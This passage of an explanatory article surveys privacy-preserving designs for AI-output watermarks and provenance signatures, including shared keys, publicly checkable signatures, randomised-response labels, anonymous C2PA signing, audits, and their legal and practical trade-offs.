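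It is harder to prove to outsiders that a mark contains nothing about the user. Some designs also try to let outsiders check marks themselves, or to hide whether a particular person used AI at all, and those goals require greater tradeoffs.

### One key for everyone

The simplest private design is an ordinary watermark with a single key for all customers, which costs the provider nothing extra. Aremu and colleagues caution that a shared key only keeps the watermark from distinguishing customers, and that a writer's subject or style may still identify her.

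They also suggest a compromise in which a group of accounts shares a key. If 1,000 of a million accounts share one, a marked text narrows the search to those 1,000. That may be harmless for customers of a large phone company, but not for a newspaper with its own key and only five reporters.

Replacing the shared key regularly limits the damage from a theft but weakens detection. With a new key each month, checking a text from the past three years would take 36 tests. In the earlier example, where 55% of the tokens in a marked text are favoured ones, the provider would need passages of about 1,190 tokens, instead of 540, to recognise half of the marked ones while keeping the chance of a false match across all 36 tests at 1%.

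Replacing keys very often could also harm privacy, because a key that lasts one minute is in effect a time-stamp, like the one in a C2PA record.

If each account has its own key, replacing the key does more for privacy, because texts from before and after the change no longer match. But Aremu and colleagues point out that this doesn't protect users from anyone who can obtain the records linking old keys to new ones.

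Users still have to take the provider's word that there is only one key, and the provider can still search its logs.

### Watermarks that anyone can check

An ordinary watermark also makes everyone depend on the provider's detector. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, gave two reasons to avoid this. Someone who wants to know whether AI wrote a summary of her medical records may not want to send it to an AI company. And if a company is accused in court of generating harmful text, it should not test that text itself. The provider can't solve this by publishing its secret key, because anyone could then use the key to watermark their own writing.

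Their design uses a pair of keys, as digital signatures do. The provider keeps the private key, which makes marks, and publishes the public key, which can only check them. The mark gets into the text in four steps:

1. The model writes a short opening passage in the normal way.
2. The software computes a hash of that passage and signs it with the private key. The signature takes up 328 bits, or 360 with error correction.
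3. The model keeps rewriting the next few words until their hash matches the next bit or two of the signature. One bit takes two attempts on average.
4. It continues in this way until the text contains the whole signature.

Anyone can check a text by hashing the same stretches, reassembling the signature and testing it with the public key. A valid signature practically never appears by chance, and a forger would have to copy a long stretch of genuine output to get one. This would greatly reduce both false alarms and the risk of someone framing a provider. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of the texts showed no clear difference in quality.

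Embedding one signature in text took about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, five to ten times the length at which the EU Code starts to require a mark in plain text. The passage containing the signature must also stay unaltered. Changing one word in every paragraph would destroy the signature but remove only part of the evidence that SynthID-Text relies on.

Images have a similar problem. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez et al., 2025) found no existing method that was robust, unforgeable and publicly checkable. C2PA is not robust because files easily lose their metadata. The public can't check ordinary image watermarks because the detector has to stay secret.

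The researchers proved that a method with all three properties can exist. As in the forgery defence Tripwire-WM, the picture would carry a hidden summary of its own content, which the provider would also sign. But attackers can make the software that computes these summaries give similar results for two different pictures. The researchers concluded that nobody could build the design without a major advance in deep learning, though more capable models seemed somewhat more resistant to the attack.

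#### Making the mark survive editing

*DHMark* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes a public text watermark sturdier by leaving the signature out of the text. The provider signs a short record, of 32 bits by default, and lists it in a registry. Each token counts as a vote on one of many yes-or-no equations derived from the record. A checker counts the votes in a text and looks for a signed record that agrees with them. Editing removes only some of the votes. In tests with 30 prompts, at least 29 of the 30 marked texts still passed after each of eight kinds of editing or reuse, and no unmarked text passed.

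The design gives a weaker guarantee in return. The signature prevents people from inventing records, but if anyone can work out how each word is counted, a forger can choose words that agree with a record the provider has already signed.

A stronger guarantee is possible in theory. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) presents a watermark that survives word substitutions and that nobody can feasibly forge. The checker can also recover the original AI text from an edited copy, which the researchers suggest a teacher could use to see how a student had changed a chatbot's answer. In the public version, though, anyone could see which words a writer had replaced. Leaving out the recovery program would probably not prevent this, because Lin and colleagues prove that every hash function of the type they use for substitutions allows someone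 to recover the differences.

*PP-Mark* marks images using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the secret behind it. People can verify the marks without using a provider's online service. Fu and colleagues describe a related method for text, PVMark, in which the provider proves that it ran its secret detector correctly. That would help a court that distrusted the provider, although the provider would presumably still see the document being checked.

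#### Publishing half of the watermark

In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland (2026) found that the harm a public detector does depends on what it shows. At most about 1% of forgeries succeeded with a detector that answered only yes or no, compared with up to 79% with one that gave a score for every token. Removal depended less on the detector, because ordinary rephrasing without one already removed their two-key watermark from 82% of texts.

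One proposed design uses two keys, one public and one private, and the software chooses between them at random for each token. Genuine text should match both keys about equally well. A forger who works from the public key upsets that balance, and the provider can test for this. The test caught most simple forgeries, but forgers who accounted for it still succeeded up to 45% of the time.

Splitting the watermark also weakens the public check. In the example with 55% favoured tokens, the public key would influence only half the choices, so its detector would need about 2,160 tokens of text instead of 540.

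Public checking also involves a trade-off between keeping documents private and preventing forgery. People who want to keep their documents private need a detector they can run themselves, but software that contains the public key would let a forger work out the score of every token. An online service that answers only yes or no gives forgers much less help, but it receives every document that people check.

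None of these designs hides the user by itself. Cohen and colleagues show that if their scheme for account numbers uses publicly checkable watermarks, the account numbers become publicly checkable too. A single published key gives users some reassurance, because they can confirm that their own text passes the same test as everyone else's, but it does not prove that the text contains no second, hidden mark.

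### Counting AI text without flagging anyone

Even a mark that doesn't identify the user can reveal that someone used AI, which is what many of Claude's users objected to. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) introduces a watermark that largely hides this too. It is meant for people who need only an overall figure, such as conference organisers who want to know what share of their peer reviews came from AI.

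The method adapts a survey technique from 1965 called randomised response. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they have ever used illegal drugs, and each person privately rolls dice that give them a 73% chance of having to answer truthfully. A "yes" from any one person proves little. But the researcher knows how often answers are false and can correct for that when estimating the share of drug users in the group.

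#### What the privacy guarantee means

Local differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one answer can reveal. For a watermark, let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model would write a response *y* without any watermark, and *q*(*y*) the probability with the watermark and a particular key. The watermark is private at level ε if, for every key and every possible response,

*e*^(−ε) × *p*(*y*) ≤ *q*(*y*) ≤ *e*^ε × *p*(*y*)

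A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1, a response is between 0.37 and 2.72 times as likely as it would be without the watermark. This limits what even someone with the key can infer from a response, however long it is.

SynthID-Text does not meet this condition. It preserves the model's probabilities on average over all possible keys, but the key in use changes them a great deal, which is why a detector can find the mark.

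#### One label for a whole response

A green list labels every token, but Han and Hashimoto give the entire response a single label. The software combines the finished response with a secret key in a hash function, and the result makes the response either green or red. In most of their tests, both colours were equally likely. The rule for choosing a response is:

1. The model writes a complete response.
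2. If the response is green, the system keeps it.
3. If it is red, the system keeps it with probability *e*^(−ε), which is 37% at ε = 1. Otherwise it discards the response and the model writes another.
4. After a set number of attempts, 20 in the tests, the system keeps the last response whatever its colour.

At ε = 1, the share of marked responses that are green is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37) = 73%

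Among texts without the watermark, about half are green. To estimate the share of marked text in a collection, an analyst with the key counts the green texts and calculates

estimated share = (share that are green − 0.50) / (0.73 − 0.50)

For example, if 1,139 of 2,000 texts are green, the green share is 57%. That is 7 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 23, so about 30% of the texts came from the system.

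#### How accurate the estimates were

Han and Hashimoto tested this with small open-weight models that continued passages of web text. In collections of 2,000 texts at ε = 1, the mean squared error was 0.0019, which is a typical error of about 4.4 percentage points (its square root). About nine in ten estimates fell within 7 points of the average estimate, which was very close to the truth.

A much harder test used only 100 essays, all answering the same question. Even with the weaker privacy of ε = 2, the mean squared error was 0.0113, a typical error of nearly 11 points. Programming problems gave worse results because the model often had too few different answers to choose from.

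An error of 4 percentage points matters little if AI wrote 30% of the texts, but it makes the estimate almost useless if AI wrote 3%. A larger collection reduces random error but does not always remove the bias from predictable responses.

#### What the method gives up

The design prevents reliable detection of any single text. If a teacher thinks there is a 10% chance that a student used the system, a green label raises that to only 14%. At the 1% false-positive rate in the earlier tests, a detector could catch about 1.5% of marked responses, while SynthID-Text caught 39% of passages at 200 tokens.

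The same limit would weaken a secret attempt to identify users. If a provider gave each of a million accounts its own key, one response could raise the probability that a particular account was its source from one in a million to at most 7.4 in a million. Users would have to trust the provider to run only this watermark, at the promised ε.

The method has practical costs too:

- **Computing.** The model wrote an average of about 1.5 responses for each one it delivered at ε = 1. SynthID-Text added less than 1% to the time for each token. A chatbot also could not show its answer word by word, because the system has to see the whole response before deciding whether to keep it.
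- **Editing.** Changing a single word gives the text a new, random label. If people edited half of the marked responses, the estimated share would fall by about half.
- **Repeated use.** The guarantee covers one response. If someone posted 100 unedited responses under one name, about 73 would be green, which is 4.6 standard deviations above chance and strong evidence that she used the system.

Han and Hashimoto argue that people who cannot be singled out have less reason to rewrite their text to escape detection. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and many people edit AI text simply to improve it.

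#### Would it satisfy the AI Act?

On its own, this watermark would almost certainly not satisfy Article 50(2). The label is machine-readable, but the Act also requires that software can detect the output as artificially generated, and software cannot do that from a label that half of all human writing also carries. The Act requires only what is technically feasible, but a provider could hardly rely on that limit while its competitors use stronger watermarks.

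Adding the private label to an ordinary watermark would defeat the label's purpose, because the watermark would reveal what the label hides. The method is better suited to places such as California, where the law does not require a mark in text. A legislature that only wanted to monitor how much AI text was in circulation could also write a law that accepted the method.

### Signing a photograph without giving a name

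Signed metadata poses the greatest privacy risk to people who sign their own work. Even if a photographer's certificate omits her name, viewers can link together everything she signs with it. Paquin compares four ways to prevent this linking.

| Method | Can viewers link her pictures? | Can the certificate's issuer trace her? | Does C2PA support it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate she makes herself, under a pseudonym | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
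| A new certificate for each picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signatures | No | No | No |
| A zero-knowledge proof about an ordinary certificate | No | No | Partly |

A self-made certificate suits an artist who wants a recognisable pseudonym, but it cannot show that a photographer works for a particular news agency. Google's Pixel 10 phones use a new certificate for each picture, which prevents viewers from linking two pictures. The issuer can still recognise every certificate, so the photographer has to trust the issuer not to keep records or hand them over.

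With BBS signatures, an agency could issue a credential containing several facts about a photographer, and she could prove one of them, such as her employer, without revealing the rest. C2PA would have to change its specification to accept BBS signatures.

The zero-knowledge method works with existing certificates. The camera signs the picture as usual, and software then replaces the signature with a proof that the picture is unchanged and that a trusted issuer's certificate was valid. Paquin has built prototypes of this and of the BBS method, but current C2PA checking tools cannot read the anonymised files.

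Anonymity could make mistakes harder to correct. Nikon was able to revoke its faulty certificates because each signature showed which certificate had made it. If a file hides the certificate, a checker may be unable to tell whether the issuer has revoked it. These methods also don't hide identifying details in the image itself, such as a recognisable street or a face reflected in a window.

### Audits and limits on access

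Most providers will probably keep ordinary watermarks with secret keys, so users will depend on outside supervision. Nemecek and colleagues set out five requirements:

- **Matched outputs.** The provider releases responses to the same prompts with and without the watermark, and a detector that gives a score as well as a verdict.
- **Disclosed settings.** The provider states how strong the watermark is and when it switches off, and for what share of each type of content.
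- **Accredited audits.** An independent body inspects how many keys exist, who holds them and how the provider assigns them.
- **A shared test protocol.** Everyone measures quality and detection in the same way and reports the results by language and type of content.
- **Interoperable detection.** People can submit a text once and get a score from each provider's detector, with known error rates.

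A provider could soon meet the first two requirements by itself. Doing so would settle arguments about quality and reliability, but it would not show whether the watermark identifies anyone. Only the audit could show that, and no accredited body exists to carry it out. Nemecek and colleagues point out that auditors already inspect key management in other security-critical fields. They also want people to be able to dispute a detector's result without relying only on the provider.

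The Code sets a deadline of February 2027 for interoperable detection. A binding test protocol may take longer. Article 50(7) allows the European Commission to impose common rules if it finds the Code inadequate, but in July 2026 the Commission found it adequate.

Aremu and colleagues focus on providers that link keys to accounts. They want rules on how many accounts share a key, how long each key lasts, and who may use the detectors and the list of accounts. They also want rules on who can authorise repeated tracing, for what purpose, and how the people affected can object. They want limits on tracing accounts similar to those the EU Code already places on the purposes of detection services and how long these services keep data.

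They have not tested these proposals, and they acknowledge that restricting access does not control people who still have it, such as police who keep the keys after a case ends. Replacing the keys when the case closed would enforce a time limit better than a written rule, as long as the police could not get the new list.

### Could a later government reverse the safeguards?

A government with enough power over a provider could reverse any of these safeguards for future content. The safeguards differ more in what happens to content that people have already published.

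| Safeguard | What a government could order | Could it then trace earlier content? |
|---|---|---|
| One shared key | A separate key for each account | Not from the mark, though logs might reveal the user |
| Replacing account keys and deleting the old lists | Keeping every list | Only if a copy of an old list survives |
| A publicly checkable mark with one public key | An additional mark with an account number | Not from the original mark |
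| One label per response | A stronger watermark | Hardly at all from a single text |
| A new certificate for each picture | Disclosure of the issuer's records | Yes, if the issuer kept them |
| Anonymous proofs for C2PA | A ban on anonymous signatures | Only if someone kept the original signed file |
| Audits and limits on access | Wider access or no audits | Yes, if the provider still has the account keys |

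The safest designs never create a link to the user. An escrow agent's key can open old messages, but if a provider uses the same watermark key for all customers, nobody can use that key to trace an old text to one of them. A design that creates the link but restricts access to it protects users only until those restrictions are lifted, because the information still exists.

Future users of a shared key have less protection, because the provider could secretly switch to a separate key for each account. Publishing the shared key makes the switch somewhat harder to hide, since new texts would stop passing the public test and anyone who kept checking would notice. But the provider could keep the public mark and add a hidden one for each account, which only an audit of its systems would be likely to find.
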